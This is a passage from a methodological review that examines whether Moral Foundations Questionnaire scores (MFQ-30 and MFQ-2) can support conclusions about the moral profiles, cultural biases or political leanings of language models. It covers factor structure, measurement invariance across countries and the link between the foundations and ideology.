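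The five-factor model fit better when researchers used only the relevance questions. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, tested it with these questions in 30 societies and found a CFI of 0.94. Combining two kinds of question may therefore be part of the reason for the poorer fit elsewhere.

### Fewer than five, or more

Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, gave the MFQ-30 and nine statements about liberty to 428 British adults recruited through social media. They used an exploratory analysis to see which clusters the answers formed, and settled on three, which they named traditionalism, compassion and liberty. The items on disrespect for authority, indecency and disgusting behavior belonged to traditionalism, with loadings between 0.64 and 0.75. The items on cruelty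 and unfairness belonged to compassion.

The statement condemning unequal inheritance loaded −0.41 on traditionalism and only 0.29 on compassion. Rejecting it was therefore a stronger sign of traditionalism than of low compassion, yet the scoring key counts the statement toward fairness.

Harper and Rhodes chose three factors partly by judgment. A comparison with random data had suggested five, but one of these consisted of two loyalty items that also fit under traditionalism, and another consisted of three items about compassion, killing and fair laws. They dropped both factors to make the measure simpler and more coherent.

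Harper and Rhodes then tested their three clusters on 322 other Britons. The three clusters had a CFI of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the original five foundations. Their CFI rose to 0.87 after five items were deleted, but this figure overstates the three clusters' advantage, because Harper and Rhodes used the same 322 people's answers to choose which items to delete, and a model of a shorter questionnaire has fewer correlations to reproduce.

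The correlations between foundations in that sample are more informative. Loyalty and authority correlated at 0.73, and care and fairness at 0.59. Random error in the scores pulls such figures down, and the usual correction is to divide by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With alphas of 0.74 for loyalty and 0.79 for authority, this gives

0.73 / √(0.74 × 0.79) = 0.95

The same correction gives correlations of 0.93 between care and fairness and 0.91 between authority and purity, but only 0.26 between care and authority. Alpha is a rough estimate of reliability, so the second decimal means little. Still, a Briton in this sample who scored high on loyalty almost always had a high level of whatever the authority items measure. A claim that a language model respects authority but not loyalty depends on a distinction that hardly showed up in these people's answers.

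In Belgium, even the division into two groups was unclear. De Buck and Pauwels gave 1,496 students in Ghent a Dutch version of the 20-item short form. The five-factor analysis didn't converge on a solution because fairness and purity were too highly correlated. A one-factor model had a CFI of 0.52, and a two-factor model with the individualizing and binding groups had 0.65. Treating purity as a third factor raised the CFI to 0.72.

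In that three-factor version, purity correlated at 0.72 with loyalty and authority, as the theory predicts, but also at 0.69 with care and fairness. Kirgis found a similar pattern in language models: those that were more severe about care were also more severe about purity. He used vignettes rather than the questionnaire, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. The questionnaire's short form is also very noisy. De Buck and Pauwels got alphas between 0.41 and 0.53 and recommended that researchers stop using the short form.

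They had more success with the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, which asks people how much they would have to be paid to do things like kick a dog in the head. Five factors gave a CFI of 0.94, but a single factor gave 0.90, and the three broader groups of items correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.84. Perhaps people who won't do one vile thing for money won't do the others either. The good fit of five factors therefore doesn't show that the five traits are separate in any useful sense.

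Zakharin and Bates found seven domains rather than five, using five samples with 11,496 people in total. They kept care and fairness unchanged but split up the binding foundations. Loyalty to family and group ("clan") separated from loyalty to country. Avoiding disgusting or unnatural things separated from sanctity, which covered chastity, God's approval and the different roles of men and women. The rest of authority became respect for hierarchy. However, a model with only these seven domains did not fit the data well.

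### How much the question format matters

Zakharin and Bates built their model in steps. The table shows the CFI at each step in their largest sample, which consisted of website visitors, and in their only non-Western sample.

| Statistical model | Website visitors (7,130) | Chinese students (452) |
|---|---|---|
| Individualizing and binding only | 0.750 | 0.585 |
| Five foundations | 0.813 | 0.607 |
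| Plus factors for relevance and agreement questions | 0.877 | 0.794 |
| Plus individualizing and binding factors | 0.913 | 0.835 |
| Plus two more foundations | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Plus a left-right "tilt" factor | 0.955 | 0.911 |
| Plus a general factor | 0.971 | 0.932 |

Accounting for the question format raised the CFI by 0.064 among the website visitors and by 0.187 among the Chinese students. Adding the two extra foundations raised it by only 0.018 and 0.036. The size of each gain depends somewhat on the order of the changes, since the first change has more misfit to remove. Even so, how a question was phrased clearly explained a good deal of people's answers.

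The tilt factor shifts a person's answers politically left or right on many items at once. In the British sample, it loaded 0.35 on the inheritance statement and −0.54 on the statement that all children need to learn respect for authority. The general factor raises every answer. It may reflect a strong concern with morality of all kinds, a wish to look good, or a habit of agreeing. Zakharin and Bates couldn't tell these apart, partly because the MFQ-30 has no reverse-worded items, on which a habit of agreeing would lower the score.

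In the final version, each answer depends on its domain, its question format, its group (individualizing or binding), the tilt and the general factor. This version has 172 adjustable values instead of 40, and extra values nearly always improve the fit. Zakharin and Bates guarded against this by developing the model on half of their British sample and testing it on the other half, where the CFI was 0.956. It was also above 0.95 in three of the four other samples. But they re-estimated the values each time, and the estimates varied. The general arrangement held up across the English-speaking samples, but that isn't enough to justify using it as a new scoring key for language models.

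Haidt had noticed the format problem years earlier. His 2016 blog post *Are moral foundations heritable?* examined 28,596 respondents' answers to an earlier 40-item version of the questionnaire. The twenty relevance items had an alpha of 0.853, and the twenty agreement items had an alpha of 0.728. A high alpha is desirable for six items about one foundation, but it is a problem here because items about five different foundations shouldn't all move together.

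By the formula for alpha, those figures correspond to average correlations of about 0.22 and 0.12. In a nationally representative American sample given ten items of each kind, Haidt got alphas of 0.89 and 0.70, which correspond to average correlations of 0.45 and 0.19. For the relevance items, then, much of the difference between respondents was in how high they rated everything. Haidt explained that some people "give really high scores, on all questions," that less educated respondents found the format difficult, and that he and his colleagues were phasing it out. Park and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 used only relevance questions.

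Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, confirmed the effect in a much larger dataset of 464,229 people across five samples. They used a bifactor model, in which each answer depends both on the item's foundation and on whether people rate its relevance or their agreement with it. This model fit much better than one that ignored format. Accounting for format also changed how strongly the foundations correlated with people's attitudes, thinking styles and moral decisions. Some published correlations between a foundation such as loyalty and an attitude therefore partly reflect how people answer questionnaires.

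Wormley and colleagues recommend keeping the relevance items and modeling the format, but they leave open what the format factors measure. Modeling the format requires a sample of respondents because it separates sources of variation among people. A researcher with only one language model's answers can't do this, but can at least report the relevance and agreement halves of the questionnaire separately.

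### How far the defenses go

Defenders of the five foundations can reasonably object that the CFI is too strict for this kind of questionnaire. The CFI measures how much better a model fits than a baseline in which no items correlate. If the items correlate only weakly, that baseline isn't very wrong, so a model has less room to improve on it. In the American sample of 26,014, the published figures imply that the baseline's RMSEA was about 0.11. The five-factor model would have needed an RMSEA of about 0.026 to reach a CFI of 0.95, although anything below 0.05 counts as close fit. Some researchers disregard the CFI for this reason.

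But weak correlations also make the RMSEA look good. In that same sample, a model in which no two moral opinions are related would have an RMSEA of 0.11, only just inside the "poor" range, which makes the five-factor model's 0.048 less impressive. It seems fairest to say that the five-factor model's errors in predicting the correlations are small, but that most of the correlations are small too.

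A related defense is that broad questionnaires rarely fit well. De Buck and Pauwels explain that the questionnaire's developers accepted lower internal consistency to cover more of each foundation with varied items. That was sensible, because six rewordings of "cruelty is wrong" would fit well but miss most of what people mean by care.

But the defense explains low alphas better than poor fit. Zakharin and Bates used the same thirty varied items and got a CFI above 0.95 in most samples once they accounted for format, tilt and the general factor. Those influences still affect a foundation score calculated in the usual way, by adding up six answers.

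Defenders can also point out that the individualizing and binding groups keep reappearing. Harper and Rhodes's compassion and traditionalism are close to them, Zakharin and Bates needed both groups to get a good fit, and a study of 27 countries recovered a similar split but not five factors. These findings are decent support for reporting two scores, or the difference between them, but they aren't evidence for five foundations. The two groups don't suffice by themselves either, since a model with only those two factors fit worse than the five-factor model in all of Zakharin and Bates's samples. The Belgian results also suggest that purity may not always belong where the theory puts it.

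In a twin study, researchers measured each foundation with two items and found the foundations unstable over time. Haidt replied that a bad measurement can't refute a theory. He compared the study to asking his eight-year-old son to draw a mountain twice, two years apart, and concluding from the drawings that the mountain had changed.

He is right about the theory, whose proponents did not derive it from questionnaire answers. Separate mechanisms can also produce highly correlated results. For example, people with long arms tend to have long legs, even though arms and legs are different limbs.

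If the foundations are real but the MFQ-30 measures them badly, a language model's MFQ-30 scores are still a poor measure of any foundations it may have. The MFQ-2 may measure the foundations better, but it can't validate conclusions that researchers drew from the MFQ-30.

### A language model that rates everything high

A general factor can change which political group a respondent appears closest to, even if the respondent's political views stay the same. The table below uses the human averages, on a 0-to-5 scale, that Park and colleagues compared with GPT-3.5's scores. The middle two rows are invented language models. One has the average moderate's profile but rates everything one point higher, and the other answers 4 to every item. The last column gives the human group with the smallest sum of absolute differences from that row, the method used by both Park and colleagues and Abdulhai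 and colleagues.

| Respondent | Individualizing mean | Binding mean | Difference | Closest human group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human moderate | 3.73 | 2.34 | 1.39 | Moderates |
| Moderate's profile plus one point | 4.73 | 3.34 | 1.39 | Conservatives |
| 4 on every item | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | Conservatives |
| Average human conservative | 3.46 | 2.91 | 0.55 | Conservatives |

Both invented models have higher binding scores than the average conservative. The one with the moderate's profile differs from conservatives by a total of 3.83 points, from moderates by 5.00 and from liberals by 6.12. Conservatives are closest because they give the highest ratings on the three binding foundations, which account for three of the five differences in the total. Any respondent who rates everything high enough will therefore tend to look conservative. Subtracting the binding mean from the individualizing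 mean corrects the mistake in this case, giving 1.39, the same as the moderate's figure.

The model that answers 4 to every item is 4.36 points from conservatives, 5.53 from moderates and 6.73 from liberals. Its individualizing-minus-binding difference is zero, which isn't neutral on this scale. The average conservative scores 0.55, so a researcher who compared the difference with human averages would place the model to the right of conservatives. But the model has expressed no preference among the foundations, and it might have given the same answers to questions on any other subject.

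The subtraction removes a uniform shift in a model's answers, but it can't create a pattern if those answers don't vary with the content of the items. Researchers should check for this variation before they interpret either number. The attention items would detect a model as extreme as this one.

The scale also stops at 5, so a model that already gives many care items a 5 can't rate them higher. A general tendency toward high ratings will therefore raise its binding mean more than its individualizing mean, which shrinks the difference between them and again makes the model look more conservative than it is.

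### Which conclusions need five traits

Of the six kinds of conclusion that researchers draw about language models, a political lean is the least affected by the failure to find five factors. Measuring it requires only a comparison of the individualizing and binding items and a check on the general factor. Zakharin and Bates's tilt factor even suggests that the left-right contrast is one of the questionnaire's more dependable measures, at least for people. At the other extreme are claims that a model has a separate internal direction for each foundation. Evidence for those claims has to come from the model's internal activity, and human factor analyses can neither support them nor rule them out.

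The other four kinds can take a modest form or an ambitious one.

| Kind of conclusion | Works with single items or two groups | Needs separate foundations |
|---|---|---|
| One model's profile | It rates care and fairness items higher than the rest | It values authority more than loyalty |
| Gaps from humans | It rates certain disloyal acts as less wrong than people do | Its loyalty foundation is weaker than people's |
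| Differences between models | One model agrees more than another that chastity is valuable | One model cares more about purity than another |
| Predicted conduct | A total predicts donations, whatever the total measures | Loyalty makes the model donate |

The modest claims still need stable answers, and those that compare models with people also need items that mean the same thing to both. They do not need the six items of a foundation to share a cause. Kirgis's results largely hold as modest claims, since he compared models and people one vignette at a time before averaging, and the factor analyses of the MFQ-30 do not bear directly on the vignettes. Shao and colleagues' main result, that fairness and care score above the other three foundations, depends only on the division into those two groups. Ranking purity, authority and loyalty against each other would require all three to be separate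 traits, and the human evidence is weakest for that separation.

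## Do scores mean the same thing in different populations?

Researchers can compare two populations' average scores only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance. The MFQ-30 has mostly failed tests of invariance, even when both populations were American. The MFQ-2 does better, though not on purity. Comparing a language model with people also requires invariance, which researchers have generally just assumed.

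### Three levels of invariance

The tests start from the equation for a single answer but allow each group its own intercept (τ) and loading (λ). In group 1, x = τ₁ + λ₁η + ε, and in group 2, x = τ₂ + λ₂η + ε. Psychologists distinguish three levels of invariance, each of which includes the one before it.

| Level | What is the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
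| Configural | Which items belong to which foundation | The overall arrangement of the foundations |
| Metric | The loadings, λ | How strongly a foundation goes with something else, such as political views |
| Scalar | The intercepts, τ | Average scores |

To test for metric invariance, researchers fit the factor model to both groups at once and force the loadings to be equal. If the model fits much worse than it does when the loadings can vary, the loadings differ between the groups. Researchers then test the intercepts the same way.

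Suppose two countries have the same average level of authority, and every authority item has a loading of 0.8 in both. In country A, the six intercepts average 2.5 on the 0-to-5 scale. The average trait level is zero, so the average score is also 2.5. In country B, four items have the same intercepts as in A, but the translations of the other two are milder and people agree with them more readily. If this adds 0.9 to each of those two intercepts, the average score in B is

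2.5 + (2 × 0.9) / 6 = 2.8

The two populations respect authority equally, but B scores 0.3 points higher. In the human averages that Park and colleagues used, American conservatives score only 0.44 points above moderates on authority, so a gap of 0.3 would look important. Surveying more people would make the estimate of this false gap more precise but would not remove it.

Differing intercepts can also hide a real difference. If people in B valued authority 0.375 standard deviations less than people in A, their expected answers would fall by 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, and the two countries would get the same score.

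Invariance tests can catch this problem because two items stand out from the other four. They can't catch a habit that affects all the items equally. If people in B simply rate everything 0.3 points higher, their expected answer to each item is

τ + 0.3 + 0.8η = τ + 0.8(η + 0.375)

The left side describes people who rate generously, and the right side describes people who respect authority more. Both predict the same answers to these six items, so no analysis of those answers can distinguish the two explanations.

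### The MFQ-30 beyond its original sample

Most psychology samples, including the MFQ-30's main validation sample, come from populations that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD). About 95 percent of the respondents in the MFQ-30 sample lived in Western industrialized countries, and all of them answered in English.

Researchers later gave the 20-item short form to college students in 27 countries, using an official language of each. They first tested the five-factor model separately in nine countries, including the United States, India and Kenya, and it failed in all nine. In each country, at least one estimated correlation between two foundations was greater than 1, which is impossible and usually means that a model has more factors than the answers can support.

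The researchers then pooled the nine countries' answers and rebuilt the five factors around the patterns they found. Only 10 of the 20 items fit best under their intended foundation. The rebuilt model ran successfully in six of the next nine countries, enough to test invariance. Its CFI was 0.870 when each country had its own loadings and intercepts, 0.819 with equal loadings, and 0.621 with equal intercepts as well. The model ran in only two of the last nine countries.

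Careless students don't seem to explain the result, because two other questionnaires in the same survey, one about personality and one about how the world works, held up better across countries. But the test was hard for the theory because everyone saw the items in the same order, which can inflate the correlations between neighboring items, and some countries had only about 140 to 220 respondents. De Buck and Pauwels also had trouble with the short form in Belgium.

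Doğruyol and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they concluded that the five-factor structure is stable across 30 societies. Part of the explanation is that their test was easier to pass. They compared two groups of societies, WEIRD and non-WEIRD, whereas the 27-country project tested each country separately. Pooling countries creates large samples, which make impossible estimates rarer, and averages out the differences between countries in the same group. Atari and colleagues call the split "problematic" because societies can be more or less WEIRD. Doğruyol and colleagues also found their good fit using relevance questions alone, while the 27-country project combined both formats.

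Neither project gives researchers grounds for comparing countries' average scores on the MFQ-30. Doğruyol and colleagues found that the items' loadings differed between the two groups, so metric invariance failed. Scalar invariance requires equal loadings and equal intercepts, so it failed too. The stability they reported exists only at the configural level.

AI researchers sometimes miss this distinction. In *The Ethics Engine*, Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025) present software for giving psychological tests to language models. They cite Doğruyol and colleagues among the evidence that MFT has been "validated across diverse cultural contexts," and argue that applying such instruments to models doesn't impose a Western framework. The Doğruyol study suggests that similar clusters of answers appear in both groups of societies, but it doesn't show that a score of 3 means the same thing in both,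 or what a 3 means when it comes from a model.

Scores may not be comparable even between groups in the same country. Don Davis and Kenneth Rice of Georgia State University led a study of Black and White Americans that found, as PsyPost reported, that the theory did not replicate well among Black people. The MFQ had metric but not scalar invariance, so the researchers could compare correlations between the groups but had no good basis for comparing their averages. Conservatism was less closely related to the binding foundations, particularly authority and purity, among Black participants. Both results recurred in a second sample of 490 people. An "American average" on this questionnaire therefore combines groups in which the same score may reflect different levels of the trait.

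Atari and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of Iranians and Americans in which the MFQ-30 failed at all three levels. The researchers also struggled to translate some items, such as the one about calling acts wrong because they are "unnatural." Among Americans, care and fairness formed one cluster and the three binding foundations formed another, with almost no connection between the two clusters, while the foundations were much more densely connected among Iranians. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of questionnaires used around the world, concludes that there is limited evidence for the MFQ's structure outside Western societies.

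### How the MFQ-2 tried to fix this

For the MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues wrote new items and tested them in several countries from the start. They dropped the relevance questions and began with 116 statements, rated from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). They cut these to 90 after testing them in the United States and India, to 71 after a round that added Iran, and to about 50 after another round in the United States, Ecuador and China. They chose the final 36 using answers from 3,902 people in 19 further countries (about 205 per country). A last study added Canada, bringing the total to 25 populations.

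The six scales are care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality seems justified, since people's scores on the two had an average correlation of only 0.21 across the 19 countries.

The fit was much better than the MFQ-30's, although how much better depends on the method. The CFI was 0.979 in an exploratory version of the model, which lets every item load on every factor. It was 0.896 across the 19 countries in the stricter version, which ties each item to one foundation. Some items would have fit better under a different foundation. For example, the loyalty item stating that a sports team's strength comes from its members' loyalty to each other loaded 0.36 on authority and only 0.10 on loyalty.

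Requiring exactly equal intercepts in 19 countries would be unrealistic, so Atari and colleagues used a method called alignment. It allows the loadings and intercepts to vary, but favors solutions in which most of them are nearly the same everywhere and a few differ a lot. By convention, scores are comparable if no more than 25 percent of these values differ. The loadings were well below that limit. Each foundation has 114 intercepts, one for each of its six items in each of the 19 countries, and the counts below correspond to the published percentages. The last two columns give the lowest and highest national averages.

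| Foundation | Intercepts that differed | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 (5.3%) | Japan, 3.03 | Egypt, 4.38 |
| Equality | 25 (21.9%) | Japan, 2.27 | Egypt, 3.56 |
| Proportionality | 13 (11.4%) | Japan, 3.14 | Egypt, 4.37 |
| Loyalty | 28 (24.6%) | Japan, 2.66 | Egypt, 4.42 |
| Authority | 19 (16.7%) | Japan, 2.67 | Nigeria, 4.21 |
| Purity | 45 (39.5%) | Ireland, 2.51 | Egypt, 4.19 |

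Loyalty passed, but one more differing intercept would have put it over the limit. Purity failed clearly, and Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing countries on it. It is the scale least suited to measuring cultural differences, yet it also had the strongest link with culture. Its correlation with a country's cultural distance from the United States was 0.43, compared with 0.25 or less for the other foundations.

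Japan has the lowest average on five of the six scales. Japanese people may put less weight on values such as compassion, merit and loyalty, or they may be more reluctant to say that any statement describes them extremely well. That reluctance would shift every item, and an invariance test can't detect such a shift.

The evidence also has gaps that matter for AI research. The 19 countries in the invariance test don't include the United States, China, India, Germany or Britain. PsyPost (2024) quotes the researchers' caveat that their respondents were educated enough to complete the surveys online.

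The usual division into individualizing and binding foundations also failed to appear in most countries. In the American sample, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed another. In 16 of the 19 countries, all six formed a single cluster, and in Peru, equality clustered with purity. Subtracting the binding mean from the individualizing mean is therefore a sensible way to summarize American answers, but may not be for Egyptian or Japanese answers.

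### Later tests of the MFQ-2

Zakharin and Bates tested the MFQ-2 in Britain and the United States and largely confirmed the six factors, except that loyalty to country again separated from loyalty to one's own group. The six factors also fit very well in a sample of 1,099 people in Turkey, and researchers have published validations from Poland and Italy. These results are encouraging, but a good fit within each country doesn't show that average scores can be compared between countries.

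A German version is in preparation. Musa, Müller and Hopp published their plan, *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, in March 2026, before collecting any data. They intend to recruit about 1,200 people online, develop the factor model on half the sample and test it on the other half. They will count a CFI above 0.95 as good and above 0.90 as acceptable. They also plan to test measurement invariance.

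In their plan, Musa and colleagues refer to the MFQ-2's "seven-point Likert scale," but the original scale has five points. If they do use seven, the German averages will have to be converted before anyone can compare them with the published ones, and even then people may not use a seven-point scale in quite the same way as a five-point one.

They also plan to exclude respondents who let an AI agent fill in the survey. Everyone has to unscramble a five-letter nonsense word at the start and say at the end whether an agent answered for them. Without such checks, a human baseline collected online may include language models' answers, which would make a model's answers seem closer to people's than they are.

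### A language model as one more population

Atari and colleagues wrote many items about emotional reactions because, according to MFT, moral judgments begin as quick feelings. Two of the six proportionality items are "It makes me happy when people are recognized on their merits" and "I feel good when I see cheaters get caught and punished." A person who disagrees with these items probably cares little about merit, but a language model might disagree because its developer trained it not to claim feelings.

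Suppose a model answers 4 to the other four proportionality items, much as people do, but answers 1 to these two. Its average is (4 × 4 + 2 × 1) / 6 = 3.0, lower than the average in any of the 19 countries. A researcher would conclude that the model cares less about merit than the Japanese do, even though it endorsed every statement about merit that didn't mention a feeling. Loyalty has a similar problem, because three of its items are about being loyal to one's country or defending it, and a model has no country.

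Researchers can't use the standard test, called an invariance test, to check whether scores mean the same thing in a model as in people. The test needs many respondents in each group, and a single model counts as only one. Testing many models would help in principle, but Kirgis had only 21, whereas Atari and colleagues had about 200 people per country.

An easier check is to compare the model's ratings with people's one item at a time. If the model is well below people on the two items about feelings and level with them on the rest, its average is misleading. If it is about equally far below people on all six, it may have a lower level of the trait, or it may just give lower ratings. Comparing the gap across foundations gives some indication of which, since a tendency to give low ratings should affect all of them.

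The same problem affects comparisons between models. If one company trains its model to say "as an AI, I don't have feelings" and another doesn't, their models could get different scores for reasons unrelated to morality.

### Models answering as people from 19 countries

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Simon Münker asked six open models to answer the MFQ-2 as someone from each of the 19 countries, 50 times per country, and compared their answers with the human data. The models came from Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba.

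His text wrongly lists the MFQ-2's dimensions as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The MFQ-2 has no liberty scale and replaces fairness with equality and proportionality. His appendix has the correct items and groups them correctly for scoring, so the mistake seems to be only in the description.

The distances he reports are harder to interpret. He calls them mean absolute differences, and they range from 0.341 to 4.790. But answers lie between 1 and 5, so no mean difference can exceed 4. The figures may be sums over the six foundations. If so, the largest would be about 0.80 per foundation, and the rankings of models and countries would stay the same.

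Münker's figures don't support his conclusion that the models represented Western countries better than non-Western ones. Averaged over the six models, the distance was 1.57 for the five European countries and 1.42 for the five African ones, and New Zealand, at 1.77, was further away than any African country. Japan was the clear outlier, at 2.97. Japanese respondents gave unusually low ratings to almost everything, so a model that ignored its instructions and gave ratings typical of other countries would end up far from Japan, even if it could describe Japanese morality accurately.

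He also argues that the models flatten moral differences between countries, and that the answers they give when assigned different nationalities are often statistically indistinguishable. The second claim is true of the smaller Mistral model, for which the assigned country made no significant difference on 34 of the 36 items. But for three of the other models, including both of Alibaba's, it made a significant difference on at least 32 items. A significance test can't show whether those models changed their answers in the right direction.

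### Models answering in eight languages

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) varied the language rather than the assigned nationality. Four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, answered official translations of the MFQ-2 in eight languages, 100 times in each. Aksoy grouped English, French, Spanish and Russian as WEIRD and Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Japanese as non-WEIRD. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average for proportionality was 4.23 in the WEIRD languages and 3.30 in the non-WEIRD ones. Most other comparisons also showed significant differences, which Aksoy takes as a sign of cultural bias.

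Part of the difference could come from the instructions. Aksoy told the models not to use any negative sentences about the subject, yet the lowest rating was "Does not describe me at all." If a model followed this rule more literally in one language than in another, it would avoid the lowest rating in that language, which would raise its scores for reasons unrelated to culture. Native speakers checked the translated instructions, but a model can still respond differently to a correct translation.

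A difference between languages also isn't necessarily a bias, because a model that represents Arabic and French speakers accurately should answer differently in the two languages if their speakers have different values. Only a comparison with the speakers can show whether the model represents them accurately. Grouping Arabic and Japanese together as non-WEIRD makes that comparison harder, because the average loyalty score is 4.42 in Egypt and 2.66 in Japan, with France in between at 3.86. A model that matched Egyptians and Japanese people perfectly would average 3.54 across the two, which doesn't describe either population.

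Aksoy compared the models with people in six of the languages, using 100 random respondents per language. The models were closest to the respondents and most consistent in English, which Aksoy attributes to the amount of English in their training data. But the respondents apparently came from the 19-country study, where those who answered in English lived in Ireland, New Zealand, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. A random sample of that group would be about 60 percent African and include no one from the American sample. On purity, these countries' averages range from 2.51 in Ireland to 3.80 in Nigeria, so a model could be close to the group's average without resembling either the Irish or the Nigerians.

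## Do the foundations measure morality or political ideology?

Researchers use foundation scores to call language models liberal or conservative because people's scores correlate with their political views. The correlation is modest in most samples, and critics dispute its cause. Some of the questions are nearly political questions themselves. The binding foundations may really measure authoritarianism, and people may choose their politics first and adjust their moral answers to match.

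### How large the difference is

MFT became famous for its prediction that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness while conservatives draw on all five foundations. Graham and colleagues tested this prediction in four studies in 2009. They asked 1,613 people how relevant various concerns were to their moral judgments. They asked 2,212 Americans similar questions and had them agree or disagree with moral statements. They asked 8,193 website visitors how much money they would want for breaking a taboo, such as renouncing their citizenship. They also counted words in Unitarian and Southern Baptist sermons. They concluded that all four studies supported the prediction.

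The table gives the political effect in the second and third studies. A value of 0.39 means that a person who is one standard deviation more conservative than someone of the same age, gender and education should score 0.39 standard deviations higher.

| Foundation | Relevance questions | Moral statements | Price for breaking a taboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.27 | −0.32 | 0.06 |
| Fairness | −0.36 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
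| Loyalty | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Authority | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Purity | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

In the last column, conservatives wanted slightly more money than liberals even for violating care and fairness. Graham and colleagues suspect that conservatives are more reluctant in general to break moral rules for money. That column also controls for religious attendance, which probably lowers the figure for purity.

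Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, combined 89 samples totalling 33,804 people with data from 192,870 visitors to YourMorals.org, the website run by the theory's proponents. The basic pattern held up, but the website's correlations were inflated, partly because its visitors were unusually interested in politics.

*Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) pooled 46 studies covering 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and found correlations "quite similar" to those of Kivikangas and colleagues. The table compares its figures with those Haidt calculated from answers collected in 2008. Positive values mean conservatives score higher.

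| Foundation | Haidt's 2008 data | Samples outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.29 | −0.15 |
| Fairness | −0.43 | −0.24 |
| Loyalty | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Authority | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Outside the United States, that share is about 15 percent for authority and politics and 2 percent for care and politics. These figures may be slightly high because Castilla-Estévez included some of the website's data.

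The strength of the correlation also depends on who answers. Kivikangas and colleagues found larger political differences in the United States and New Zealand than in European countries, and patterns that differed between Black and White respondents. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas adds that among Black and Hispanic people with little interest in politics, liberals and conservatives did not differ at all. Castilla-Estévez found weaker correlations in samples that were more conservative on average.

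The two meta-analyses disagree about whether it matters which political labels a study uses. Kivikangas found that the liberal-conservative scale correlates mainly with loyalty, authority and purity, and the left-right scale mainly with care and fairness. Castilla-Estévez found no significant difference between the labels. If Kivikangas is right, a model with low scores on loyalty, authority and purity but average scores on care and fairness might be liberal on social issues without being left-wing on economic ones.

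### Political content in the questions

When Graham and colleagues wrote their relevance questions, they excluded anything with an obvious connection to partisan politics. They worried that respondents would otherwise answer the way they thought a liberal or a conservative should.

They did not apply this rule to the moral statements. They deliberately made one of the four statements for each foundation about government policy. The loyalty statement was that the government should improve the well-being of its own nation, sometimes at other nations' expense. The authority statement was that laws should always respect "the traditions and heritage of the country." The purity statement was that the government should help people "live virtuously and avoid sin." A person can reject all three and still be loyal to friends, respectful at work and prudish about sex.

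The effect of politics on loyalty was 0.11 with the relevance questions and 0.67 with the statements. The four loyalty statements had an alpha of only 0.24, which implies an average correlation of about 0.07 among them. So the statements had very little in common, and what they did have in common went closely with politics. (Such weak correlations also make the 0.67 itself uncertain.)

The MFQ-30 has fewer statements about policy, but it still includes items on love of country, pride in its history, society's traditions, and chastity. If conservatives score higher than liberals on only the two loyalty items about their country, their mean loyalty score will still be higher, and a researcher who sees only the mean will conclude that conservatives value loyalty more in general.

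Castilla-Estévez found some evidence that the correlation between the foundations and politics depends on the questions asked. With other factors held equal, the correlation was about 0.12 higher for loyalty, 0.17 for authority and 0.20 for purity with the MFQ-30 than with other moral foundations scales. He thinks this may point to a problem with the scales' validity, since the choice of scale shouldn't make much difference.

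The evidence linking the foundations to ideology is also somewhat circular. When Haidt compared longer and shorter versions of the questionnaire, he used their correlation with ideology to help judge their quality. In their plan for the German MFQ-2, Musa and colleagues predict that conservatism will correlate at 0.15 or more with proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. This is a fair test of what MFT predicts, but if researchers prefer questionnaires that separate the left from the right, the separation is weak evidence that the two sides have different moralities.

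Defenders can reply that political content isn't always a flaw in the questionnaire. Perhaps conservatives love their country more because they value loyalty more, in which case deleting the items about country would hide a real difference. The sermons offer some support, since they don't depend on questionnaire answers. Words related to authority made up 0.98 percent of the Baptist sermons and 0.46 percent of the Unitarian ones.

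Loyalty words, however, were more than twice as common in the Unitarian sermons. Graham and colleagues then had raters read the most influential words in context, without knowing which church each passage came from. They found that the Unitarians often used these words to reject group loyalty, so the result fit the prediction. The two churches also differ in theology, and Baptist talk of sin is weak evidence about secular conservatives.

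### Whose group and whose authority

A better way to separate loyalty from politics is to change whom the loyalty is to, as Frimer, Gaucher and Schaefer (2014) did for authority. Conservatives viewed obedience more favorably than liberals did when the authority was one conservatives tend to like, such as a military officer. Liberals viewed it more favorably when the authority was an environmentalist. The two groups largely agreed when the authority was politically neutral, such as an office manager.

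*Moving Morality Beyond the In-Group* describes a similar approach for all the foundations, with separate items about the respondent's own group and about other groups. The table shows how strongly liberalism predicted each kind of score in one sample of about 400 people.

| Items | About one's own group | About other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | −0.38 | −0.04 |

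Liberals scored lower than conservatives on the binding foundations only when the items were about their own group, and higher on care and fairness mainly when the items were about other groups. This suggests that the two sides differ less in their moral principles than in whom they apply them to. The bottom right figure is the least certain of the four because two earlier samples in the same research showed a small political difference there.

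Voelkel and Brandt also concluded, in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, that the effect of ideology depends on the target group. People may still have a general sense of loyalty or authority. But a questionnaire that mentions the country and the army, and never a trade union, will overstate conservatives' loyalty relative to liberals'.

### Authoritarianism by another name

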